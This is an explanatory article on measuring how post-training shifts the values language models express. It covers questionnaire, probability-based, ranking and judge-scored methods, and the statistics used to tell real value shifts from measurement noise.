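# How instruction tuning and preference training change the values a language model expresses, and how far the measurements can be trusted

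## Base models, tuned models and what counts as a value

Large language models answer questions about politics, morals and how to live, and their answers lean in recognisable directions. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and gives the kind of answer people prefer. To measure how post-training affects these leanings, researchers ask a model the same questions before and after post-training, score the answers and subtract one set of scores from the other. They call the difference a value shift or value drift, and they often interpret it as a change in the model's values.

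Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, illustrate the idea with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A model that has not gone through post-training may continue this text in any way a web page might, with a forum user's angry reply, say, or a paragraph of news about a border bill. A model that has gone through it will almost always address the question, perhaps by laying out the arguments on each side, perhaps by making a case for keeping the border open. In the illustration, the earlier model's answer is neutral towards immigration and the later model's answer supports it. (Support means support for immigration, the topic. An answer of "yes, stop it" counts as opposition.)

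### From base model to assistant

The earlier of the two is the base model, which developers have trained only to predict what comes next in a document. Most of the documents come from the web. For example, crawled web pages account for 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published training collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens to Agents*. People on every side of the immigration question wrote pages like these. To predict them well, a model has to track who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of continuing a speech by Barack Obama, which requires some model of Obama. A base model therefore has no fixed speaker, and the text before a question strongly influences whose answer it produces. Its output still carries information about people. When *Post-training makes large language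 models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, the base model matched human behaviour better in almost every pairing.

A base model can serve as a rough assistant if the experimenter writes the input as a dialogue and lets the model continue the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues describe an early set-up that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Bhatia and colleagues only add the word "Response:" after the question. In both cases, the recorded answer depends on the text the experimenter chose to add as well as on the question.

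Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. The examples may come from real chatbot conversations or from another model. For Alpaca, a widely used dataset, a language model expanded 175 human-written examples into tens of thousands. From this stage on, the model counts as a tuned model.

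Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer to be better. Some methods (PPO is the best known) first train a separate reward model to imitate those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Others, such as DPO and SimPO, learn from the pairs directly, without a reward model. The judges may have chosen answers for their helpfulness, honesty or style, but training on any of these choices can also change the views the model expresses, for example on immigration, without anyone intending it.

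Some models then go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put their assistant models through all three stages in this order, and extended the last one to general chat, where no program can simply check the answer. They also released variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the larger of their two model sizes (32 billion parameters), base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

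Base training and tuning can overlap. Late in Olmo 3's base training, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A comparison that starts from the Olmo 3 base model therefore misses any effect this substantial amount of assistant-like text had on the model's answers. Often, no base model is available for comparison. Companies seldom let outsiders query the base versions of their proprietary models, and even some models with public weights lack an available base version. Ettinger and colleagues give Qwen 3 32B as an example.

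### Values, stances, opinions and habits

Bhatia and colleagues distinguish a model's stances from its values. A stance is the explicit position that one answer takes on one question: support, neutral or oppose. Values are the "latent, subjective positions" that underlie such answers. Nobody can observe a latent position, so the researchers estimate it. They ask the model many questions on a topic, collect several answers to each, and average the probability of each stance across the answers. A model has a pro-immigration value, in this sense, if its answers about immigration receive a high average probability of support. Averaging reduces the influence of any single question, but the result is still a summary of stances, not a measurement of the underlying positions that the researchers define as values.

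In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define a value more loosely, as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. They judge this from patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. For example, if a user complains that a job does not suit them and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the answer expresses "personal agency". They extracted 3,307 such values from 308,210 subjective conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Helpfulness was the most common, appearing in 23.4% of conversations, followed by professionalism at 22.9%.

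The two definitions can classify the same text differently. If a model answers the immigration question by setting out both sides and declining to choose, the answer is neutral under the first definition and adds nothing to a value for or against immigration. Under the second, it may well express a value such as epistemic humility, which is one of those that Huang and colleagues found. A training stage that made a model more even-handed would therefore look like a loss of values under the first definition and a gain under the second.

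*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses definitions from social psychology to distinguish the three terms. An attitude is a lasting orientation towards an object, and an opinion is its visible expression. A value covers many objects, belongs to a group and usually changes more slowly. The view that immigration should fall this year is an opinion. A preference for national cohesion over free movement would be closer to a value if it also showed in answers about trade and language law. By this standard, a score for immigration alone measures something closer to an attitude. Ma and colleagues do not insist on the distinction and recommend studying all three together, partly because a model trained on many people's writing may produce several perspectives where a person would have one.

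The social-science definitions also require an agent who does the evaluating, and Ma and colleagues treat the language model itself as that agent. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute values to the model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character whose lines a tuned model writes, much as one can discuss the values of a character in a novel without attributing them to the printing press. On their account, post-training mainly refines that character, though they are unsure how complete the account is and leave open whether anything else steers the output. If they are even roughly right, comparing a model before and after post-training means comparing many possible characters with one particular character, and it is not obvious that the two have values in the same sense.

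Models also have habits, such as refusing, hedging and agreeing, which recur largely regardless of topic. These habits are easily scored as values. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, use GPT-4o to label stances. It has only three labels to choose from, and its instructions place answers that avoid a stance under "neutral". A refusal to discuss immigration, a balanced essay about it and a base model's rambling text about visa forms can therefore all be labelled neutral.

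A tendency to agree similarly distorts questionnaire results. Many questionnaires contain items worded in opposite directions, so a consistent respondent who agrees with one kind will disagree with the other. In human data, the averages for the two kinds correlate at −.69 to −.82. *GYROval* (2026) cites findings that in language models they correlate at +.61 to +.81, meaning that the models that agreed more with a set of statements also agreed more with their opposites.

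In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that language models do have values, which they define as a latent and stable preference structure reflected in a model's subjective judgements across contexts. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with survey data from about 95,000 people. The advanced models clustered tightly, and most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. On a task of predicting emojis, however, two leading models gave inconsistent answers to more than half the queries over five identical runs, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as movement around a stable centre. The clustering is good evidence that the models share some regularity, but weaker evidence that they have a value system, because a shared habit of agreeing with pleasant-sounding statements would also make them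 cluster, and emoji predictions reveal little about what a model favours.

### Two readings of a measured shift

Suppose the immigration score moves from neutral to supportive. The model's dispositions may have changed, so that its output favours immigration more than before over a wide range of requests, including ones that look nothing like a test. Another possibility is that its way of answering the test changed. It may now address the question, use the full range of options, or agree more readily, while any leaning it had may be unchanged. Both changes can happen in the same training run. A disposition here is only a tendency to produce one kind of text over another, so neither explanation assumes that the model holds values as a person does.

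The base model OLMo-2-7B is an extreme case of the second reading. It selected the same answer option on 98.7% to 100% of the value questions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). Those answers contain almost no information about values, and any training that made the model respond to the content of the questions would shift them.

Psychologists distinguish a trait from the test that measures it, and their concept of reliability also applies to language models. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's economic score on a political questionnaire differed by 2.125 points between Spanish and English. When the researchers reworded the items without changing their substance, the difference was −0.031.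 Four of the five models still showed a consistent difference between the languages under the new wording, so the general finding held, although the original figure for GPT-3.5 did not.

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality and then set them ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas. The test scores did not predict how the models behaved on these tasks. For sexism and racism, models with better scores even tended to behave worse. Nearly all the models were tuned, so the study doesn't show the effect of training, but it suggests that a change in such a score would be weak evidence of a change in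 behaviour.

A before-and-after comparison also requires what *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls measurement invariance, meaning that the test works the same way for every model that takes it. A questionnaire could be reliable and valid for tuned models but fail this requirement because the base model treats it as text to continue.

Testing base and tuned models with the same procedure helps, up to a point. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) did this for four pairs of models, using the probabilities they assigned to numbered options and averaging over both orders of the list. Questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. A second, standardised measure of the same three qualities rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Instruction tuning clearly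 changed the questionnaire answers, but the second measure did not show a general move towards kindness.

For factual questions, researchers can also look inside the model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements, some of them negated, were true. He also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether each statement was true from the model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in every model, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. On another task, telling human-written from machine-written German, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the probes separated the texts well. Training had therefore mostly changed how information reached the answer, though in the four models that Laubrock traced in detail, the internal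 representation of the negated statement also played some part, and in one of them a large part. The experiment shows that what the second reading describes does happen in real models. It doesn't show how often this happens with values, because questions about truth and authorship have correct answers to check against, while a question such as whether to stop immigration does not.

A value shift is evidence for the first reading, that training changed the model's disposition, only if both checkpoints (saved copies of the model from before and after the training) gave usable answers, the answers were obtained in the same way, and the scorer treats rambling and polished text alike. The shift also has to reappear when the wording changes and when the task no longer resembles a questionnaire. Even then, it would be unclear what produces the tendency. Huang and colleagues, whose data came from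 real use, concede that conversations alone can never fully determine underlying values. On either reading, a user who asks about immigration gets the supportive answer, but only a changed disposition gives reason to expect that the same model will also summarise a border bill differently.

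## How a model's answers become a value score

A value shift is the difference between two scores, so every choice that goes into the scores also affects the shift. Researchers first choose a standard for comparison, which may be a theory that lists values or a record of how people answered a survey. Then they choose a way to turn a model's output into numbers that fit that standard. The five main ways of doing this produce numbers that mean different things.

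### Theories and surveys as yardsticks

Much of this research uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) treats values as goals that help people meet three universal requirements: biological needs, coordination with others, and the welfare and survival of groups. The original theory has ten values in four categories.

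| Group | Values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action. Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge. Hedonism: pleasure for oneself. |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by society's standards. Power: control over people and resources. |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability. Conformity: not upsetting others or breaking norms. Tradition: respect for inherited customs and religion. |
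| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself. Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature. |

The ten values form a circle. A single action can serve neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, but pursuing stimulation tends to interfere with security, which is on the opposite side. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they like, and a later version of the theory divides it into 19 values.

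*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites findings from 82 countries in support of the theory. Individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but most societies, on average, rank the values in a similar order. A model whose ranking matches one country's average will therefore tend to match many others, so a match with any one country is less informative than it sounds.

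Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, covers only moral concerns, so it leaves out some of Schwartz's values, such as having a good time. It groups these concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People who take its questionnaire rate how much certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered, matter to their moral judgements.

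The World Values Survey and national opinion polls are collections of human answers, not theories. Researchers have run the World Values Survey in waves since 1981, in around a hundred countries, with questions about religion, family, work, trust and government. National polls cover one country in more detail. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, and the polls include enough background information about respondents to compare a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

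Unlike a value profile, which only describes a model's answers, a conformity score compares them with a target, and the choice of target can decide the result. Santurkar and colleagues make this point about their own measure, noting that a model may not be able to align with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. For example, the same answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 against liberal Americans and 0.661 against very conservative ones.

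Targets taken from a theory raise the same difficulty. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents Confucianism by benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and modern liberalism by universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. Advice to take a job abroad against one's parents' wishes could score high on liberalism and low on Confucianism. The researchers concede that tying liberalism to hedonism may oversimplify it, and a liberal who agrees could fairly object to the liberalism score too.

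### Ratings on a questionnaire

The Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-40, consists of 40 short descriptions of people. One of Schwartz's examples for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time", and one for conformity is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, which lets them express values they may never have put into words.

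*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* describes how to give this test to a model. The researchers showed the model one description at a time and told it to reply with one of six phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and nothing else. They converted the phrases to numbers from 1 to 6 and repeated each item with the options in reverse order. Then they averaged all the ratings for each value, which gave ten scores. (Schwartz's overview prints the scale as 0 to 6, so raw scores from different studies may not be directly comparable.)

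A high average can mean that a model favours a value or that it gives high ratings to everything. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the model's mean rating over all items from its average for each value, a method adapted from Schwartz's work with people. If a model averages 5.2 on benevolence, 3.1 on power and 4.4 overall, its corrected scores are +0.8 for benevolence and −1.3 for power. If training then raised every rating by half a point, the corrected scores would not change.

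The correction also has a drawback, because corrected scores are relative. If a model rated power lower and changed nothing else, its corrected scores for the other nine values would each rise slightly.

The method assumes that a model's "like me" answers reflect something about the model that also shows in its other output. Even for people, the scores are fairly rough. Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.64 for the ten values of the PVQ-40 (alpha measures how consistently people answer the items for one value, and its maximum is 1). The questionnaire separated all ten values in only 44% of 97 human samples, although it separated at least eight in 88%.

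### Probabilities of answer letters

A rating records only the answer that a model gave. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities also learn how close it came to giving a different one. Santurkar and colleagues present each poll question with lettered options and record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next token. They ignore all other continuations, set the refusal option aside for a separate comparison, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is a distribution over the options, which they compare with the distribution of human answers to the same question:

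$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1} \right)$$

Here Q is the set of questions and |Q| is the number of questions. D₁(q) and D₂(q) are the two distributions for question q, usually the model's and a human group's. N is the number of options, excluding the refusal. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all of the probability by one option counts as a distance of 1. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when all of one distribution's probability is on the first option and all of the other's is on the last. Dividing by N − 1 therefore gives a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 makes 1 a perfect match. The formula then averages the results over the questions.

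To calculate the distance, the researchers number the options in order. A final hedging option, such as "About the same", gets the mean of the other numbers. Suppose everyone in a survey chose "A great deal", the first of four options. A model that put all its probability on the next option, "A fair amount", would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and a model that put it all on the last option, "Not at all", would score 0. A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same score.

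The score is also higher when the model's answers are spread across the options in the same way as people's. Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the last. A model that always picks the first option, the most popular one, scores 0.67. A model that gives each option 25%, perhaps because it has not processed the question, scores higher, at 0.83. A fall in this score after training could therefore simply mean that the model's answers have become more definite.

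The main assumption is that the relative probabilities of the letters represent a spread of opinion. Rescaling hides the letters' total probability, so a model that gave the four letters 90% of its probability can end up with the same distribution as one that gave them 2%. The probabilities can also depend on the order of the options, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options shuffled.

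### Choices between values

A model can rate every value on a questionnaire highly, so researchers make it choose between values to find out which take priority. *LitmusValues* (Chiu et al., 2026) uses dilemmas about risky AI behaviour, such as seeking power, and infers a model's priorities from its choices across the whole set. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren et al., 2026) had models rank 140 moral statements by priority. It divided each ranking into nine columns of fixed sizes, with eight statements in the top column and 28 in the middle one, and compared it with the columns that 35 people had filled under the same rules. The paper describes the human result as a reference for these statements and this sample, not as universal morality.

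To rank a longer list of values, researchers can combine many comparisons between two values. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Tim used a public collection of 43,960 user requests, each of which sets two values against each other. In one, a volunteer on a cold case asks how police recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. Its reply received 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won that comparison.

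*Where Do LLM Values Come From* uses the same requests with 265 values and describes the grading in more detail. Each request comes with 14 sample replies illustrating seven levels for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). A judge model uses these samples to score the tested model's reply on both scales, and the value with the higher score wins the comparison.

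A Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins and losses into a ranking. It gives every value i a strength θᵢ and predicts the result of a contest from the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best account for the observed results, much as chess ratings are calculated. Tim also included a bias term, because the wording of many requests favours one of the two values. For GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted strength was 1.71 for "dramatic craft" and −0.02 for "narrative restraint". Ignoring the bias term, the formula predicts that dramatic craft would win about 85% of contests between them. For Grok-4, the strengths were 3.69 and −3.41, so the predicted share is 99.9%.

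Only the winner counts, so the 2–0 win in the cold case adds as much to legal justice's score as a 6–0 win would have. The method also assumes that each value has the same strength in every situation. Tim tested this assumption 50 times by fitting the statistical model to 90% of the contests and predicting the rest. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. A single ranking therefore summarizes Grok-4's replies reasonably well but o4-mini's poorly, and a change in o4-mini's ranking would be hard to interpret.

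### Free text and a scorer

Models normally answer in prose, and someone or something then has to decide what the prose expresses. Bhatia and colleagues do this for stances. They use 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, which they derived from prompts by people in 75 countries. The model under test writes five answers to each question. GPT-4o labels each one, and the researchers average its probabilities for "support", "neutral" and "oppose" over all the answers on a topic:

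$$v(T) = \text{average over questions } x \text{ and answers } y \text{ of } p(s \mid x, y, T)$$

T is the topic and s is one of the three stances. The output is three numbers that add up to 1. A support score of 0.5 can mean that half the answers clearly support the topic, or that GPT-4o gave support a probability of about 0.5 for every answer. The method relies on the labels accurately describing what the text expresses, and being equally accurate for every checkpoint. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% of them.

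A scorer can also grade how strongly a text expresses a given value. *PICACO* writes prompts that make a model express several values at once without training, but its scoring procedure would work just as well for comparing checkpoints. The judge, again a language model, receives a request, the reply, and each value's name and definition. It scores each value from 1 to 5 and gives a short reason. For the Confucian set, it might give a reply 5 for benevolence, 3 for conformity, 2 for tradition and 4 for security, an average of 3.5. Jiang and colleagues collect nine replies to each of 800 test requests and average the scores over replies, values and requests.

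For the Schwartz values they add one more step, because a model with instructions to express tradition may lecture about tradition and ignore the question. The judge also rates the relevance of the reply from 1 to 5, and the final score is

$$\text{conformity} = \text{average value score} \times \frac{\text{relevance}}{5}$$

A reply with an average of 3.5 and a relevance of 4 gets a conformity score of 2.8, the same as a fully relevant reply with an average of 2.8. Lowering the score for less relevant replies makes sense for judging prompts, but it could mislead in a comparison of checkpoints, because a base model that went off topic would lose points even if its text expressed the same values as the tuned model's.

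The template defines the values but not the five levels. It also gives the judge no instruction for distinguishing a reply that opposes tradition from one that doesn't address it. To check the judge, Jiang and colleagues had three people score a tenth of the test data for the two Schwartz sets, and the human scores agreed closely with the judge's. All of those replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned model, so the check provides little evidence of how the judge would handle a base model's text.

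### Prepared answers with known links to values

Han and colleagues doubted that a scorer's label is enough. They asked people how similar texts from two value-labelled datasets were to their own thoughts. They reasoned that people who care about power should identify with a text that expresses power more than other people do. The ratings matched the labels for only 5% of the texts from one dataset and 10% from the other. This is a demanding test, since a reader can recognise ambition in a text that ambitious people would not agree with. Still, it shows that a text's value label is a poor guide to whether people who hold that value will identify with the text.

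The researchers therefore built a new set of items from people's reactions. They collected 104 requests from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. (An earlier attempt to have it write replies for particular values succeeded only 11.25% of the time.) The study had 681 participants, and about 46 of them rated each of the 520 replies for similarity to their own thoughts. All participants also filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers linked a reply to a value if its ratings correlated with the raters' scores on that value, with an absolute correlation above 0.3 and p below 0.05.

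*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found 549 links between replies and Schwartz values, out of 5,200 possible pairs. With 46 raters per reply, roughly 200 pairs would pass the threshold for a link by chance alone, so a fair number of the individual links may be accidental. The links are still informative as a group, because when the paper re-estimated them from four fifths of the participants, they predicted the remaining fifth's ratings better than chance.

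Han and colleagues had models rate the replies on a six-point scale, as the human participants had done. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* drops the rating and calculates how probable it is that the model would write each reply itself. It uses only the positive links, 286 in total. The score for a value c is

$$V_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \left( \frac{1}{k_x} \sum_{y} \log P(y \mid x) \right)$$

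Here x runs over the n requests that have at least one reply linked to c, and y runs over the k_x linked replies to request x. The last term, log P(y | x), is the log probability that the model assigns to the whole reply y after request x, calculated by adding the log probabilities of its tokens. The formula averages within each request, then across requests, so a request with three power-linked replies counts the same as a request with one. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means that the model is more likely to write such replies. The researchers interpret only the order of the ten values. Some positions in that order are based on few replies, since self-direction has 11 linked replies, while power has 64.

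Every extra token lowers a reply's probability, so values with long replies get worse scores. When the researchers averaged the log-probabilities per token instead of summing them, the mean correlation between this ranking and the PVQ-40 ranking fell from 0.31 to −0.04. Neither method is obviously right. The sum measures the probability of the complete reply, and the average reduces the penalty for length.

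The method assumes that the probability a model assigns to one exact wording, written by GPT-4o, reflects its tendency to give that kind of reply. As a partial check, the researchers had each model write ten replies of its own and ranked them with the five prepared ones. The highest-ranked prepared reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15 across all eight models, but for two of the models the median was 11.

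### One question, three results

The question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" can go through three of these methods. The figures that follow are invented.

The letter method needs a question with lettered options, say from A, "definitely yes", to D, "definitely no". If the model gives them probabilities of 5%, 15%, 50% and 30%, and the shares in a population survey are 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%, the Wasserstein distance between the two is 0.45. The alignment score is then 1 − 0.45/3, or 0.85. This score measures how close the model is to the population, but it doesn't show that the model is more favourable towards immigration.

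For stance classification, the model writes five answers, and the scorer's average scores are 0.60 for support, 0.35 for neutral and 0.05 for oppose. The model's answers therefore lean toward support, but these scores don't measure how they compare with people's answers.

For the third method, suppose that human ratings have linked a prepared reply arguing for keeping the border open to universalism, and another arguing for closing it to security. The model assigns them log-probabilities of −120 and −131. Neither number means much alone, but the first is higher, so universalism scores higher. But if the first reply has 80 tokens and the second has 100, the average log-probabilities per token are −1.50 and −1.31, and security scores higher on that measure.

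Now suppose training makes the model choose C, "probably no", every time. Its alignment with the population falls from 0.85 to 0.70, but its average position, counting A as 1 and D as 4, only moves from 3.05 to 3.00. One researcher could correctly report that the model had become less representative of the population, and another that its average position on immigration had barely changed.

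## How the size of a shift is calculated and told apart from noise

Bhatia and colleagues call the difference between two checkpoints' scores drift magnitude and calculate it separately for each stance:

$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Here v_t(T)_s is the average probability of stance s on topic T at checkpoint t, and t and t′ are the start and end of a training stage. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its drift magnitude is +0.15. The three stance probabilities add up to 1, so their drift magnitudes add up to 0, and a small change in one stance can accompany large, opposite changes in the other two. In one run of preference training with DPO, support for immigration rose by only 0.02, while opposition rose by 0.10 and neutral answers fell by 0.12.

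Drift magnitude uses only the two endpoints. A stance that rises and then falls back gets a magnitude of zero. Bhatia and colleagues therefore add a second measure, drift time:

$$\eta = \frac{\eta^{ext}}{\eta^{total}}$$

Drift time is the fraction of a stage's training steps completed when the stance probability first comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in that stage. In one instruction-tuning run, the probability of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09, so it was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps.

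Drift time depends on both the speed of the change and the precision of the measurement. A noisier measurement has a wider interval, so the curve enters it sooner and the shift looks faster. Drift time can't be measured more finely than the gap between saved checkpoints. Nearly all the drift times that Bhatia and colleagues list for DPO and SimPO are multiples of 0.14, as they would be with about seven checkpoints per run. If a stance hardly moves, its peak is mostly noise, so its drift time means very little.

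### Comparing whole profiles

For a profile of several values, the usual measure of size is the Euclidean distance. Zhang and colleagues use it in *Do LLMs Have Values?* to measure how far an intervention moves a model's scores for the ten Schwartz values:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i \left( v_{after,i} - v_{before,i} \right)^2}$$

The distance doesn't show which values moved or in which direction. It also can't be negative, so errors in the individual scores accumulate instead of cancelling. If training changes nothing, but the measured change in each of the ten values has a typical error of 0.05, the distance will still be about 0.16.

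A rank correlation compares only the order of the values. With no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of values and dᵢ is the difference between value i's rank before training and its rank after. It equals 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

One shift can be larger than another when measured by distance but smaller when measured by rank correlation. The table shows three changes that training might make to a hypothetical model that scores 4.0 on benevolence, 3.8 on universalism, 3.5 on security and 2.5 on power. "Centred" means that each profile's average has been subtracted first.

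| Hypothetical change | Distance | Distance, centred | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores rise by 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Power alone rises by 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Benevolence falls by 0.15, universalism rises by 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.8 |

Only the smallest change affects the rank correlation, because it swaps two nearly tied values. A uniform rise in all scores does not affect it, and neither does a large rise in the score for power that leaves power in last place.

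*Where Do LLM Values Come From* uses rank correlations to compare the scores of 265 values between one model's training stages. The scores are Bradley–Terry strengths, which only measure values relative to each other. Adding the same number to every strength would leave the predicted result of every comparison unchanged, so no statistic computed from these strengths could detect a uniform rise across all the values.

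Near-ties also mean that noise alone can push a rank correlation below 1. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect with a bootstrap, which involves drawing many new datasets from the original one with replacement, recalculating the scores for each and checking how well the results agree. If two resamplings of the same checkpoint typically correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.95 between two checkpoints is no evidence of change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* uses bootstrap stability similarly, to estimate the best result that any method of predicting value changes could achieve. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels's short account of the same research, reports a correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes from DPO. Comparing that figure with such a ceiling is more informative than comparing it with 1, because no method can predict the part of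 a measured change that is noise.

To find out whether two training runs push a model in the same direction, researchers can compare the shifts themselves. If a and b are the two lists of changes, one entry per value, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine between two shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores their size, so a tiny shift and a huge one can have a cosine of 1.

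A general rise in scores can push the cosine between two runs close to 1, even when the runs differ in which values rise most. Suppose one run changes four values by 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and another changes them by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The cosine is 0.96, so the runs seem to agree almost perfectly. After subtracting each run's average change of 0.5, the cosine is −1, because the value that rose most in one run rose least in the other.

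If two shifts are calculated from the same base model scores, any error in those scores enters both shifts. The cosine between the shifts would then tend to be around 0.5 even if neither training run had any effect and the measured changes were only equally large random errors. Measuring the base model separately for each shift removes this overlap, provided that the two measurements don't share other errors.

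Zhang and colleagues also report angles, but they first compress the ten-value profiles onto a two-dimensional map, then measure distances and angles there relative to a human reference point. They make the map with UMAP, which places similar profiles near each other but distorts the original space, so an angle of 17° on the map may not equal 17° between the profiles. To compare models with human populations, they return to the ten original values and use a distance that combines the difference in averages with the difference in spread. Including spread would reveal a training run that made a model's answers more uniform without moving their average, which the simple profile distance misses.

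### Why the units matter

A rise of 0.38 in the probability of neutral answers can't be compared directly with a rise of 0.88 points on a six-point questionnaire, because the units differ. Dividing each rise by the range of its scale gives 0.38 and 0.18, which reverses the apparent order but still assumes that models use the full range of both scales. It is better to divide by the standard deviation of scores in a reference group of models. A change of half a point is large if that standard deviation is 0.25 and small if it is 2. Because the result depends on the group, studies need to use the same one to be comparable.

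Standardising a profile usually means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average, which Han and colleagues also do with questionnaire ratings, removes any real change that affects all values equally. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how strong the model's preferences are. If benevolence is 0.4 above the average and power 0.4 below it, and training doubles every value's distance from the average, the standardised profile stays the same.

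*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) only subtracts each model's average, so that differences in style between models don't distort the comparison. The changes it reports are therefore relative to the model's other values.

Two scores with the same range can give different sizes for the same effect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* measures how strongly models exaggerate an imbalance between two groups' opinions in their training data. The main score counts only the model's most probable answer, so a 60% to 40% preference for one group's answer scores the same as a 90% to 10% preference. A score based on the full probabilities still showed exaggeration, but less of it for all five sequences of training methods, with the largest decrease for instruction tuning alone. Whether one training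 method appears to shift values more than another may therefore depend on the score.

### An interval around a shift

Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers ask two checkpoints the same 50 questions about immigration and calculate the change in support for each question. The average change is the shift, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard error of the average is

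$$SE = \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.05$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.10 on either side. A shift of 0.05 has an interval from −0.05 to 0.15, so the data can't distinguish it from zero. A shift of 0.38 has an interval from 0.28 to 0.48 and is clearly not zero. Bhatia and colleagues do use 50 questions per topic, and 0.38 is one of their results, but the standard deviation here is invented. If it were right, some of the changes that they describe as minimal in preference training would be real too, since the largest is 0.27.

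The calculation pairs the answers to each question before and after training. This is better than comparing two separate averages because some questions attract support from almost any model, and pairing removes those differences between questions.

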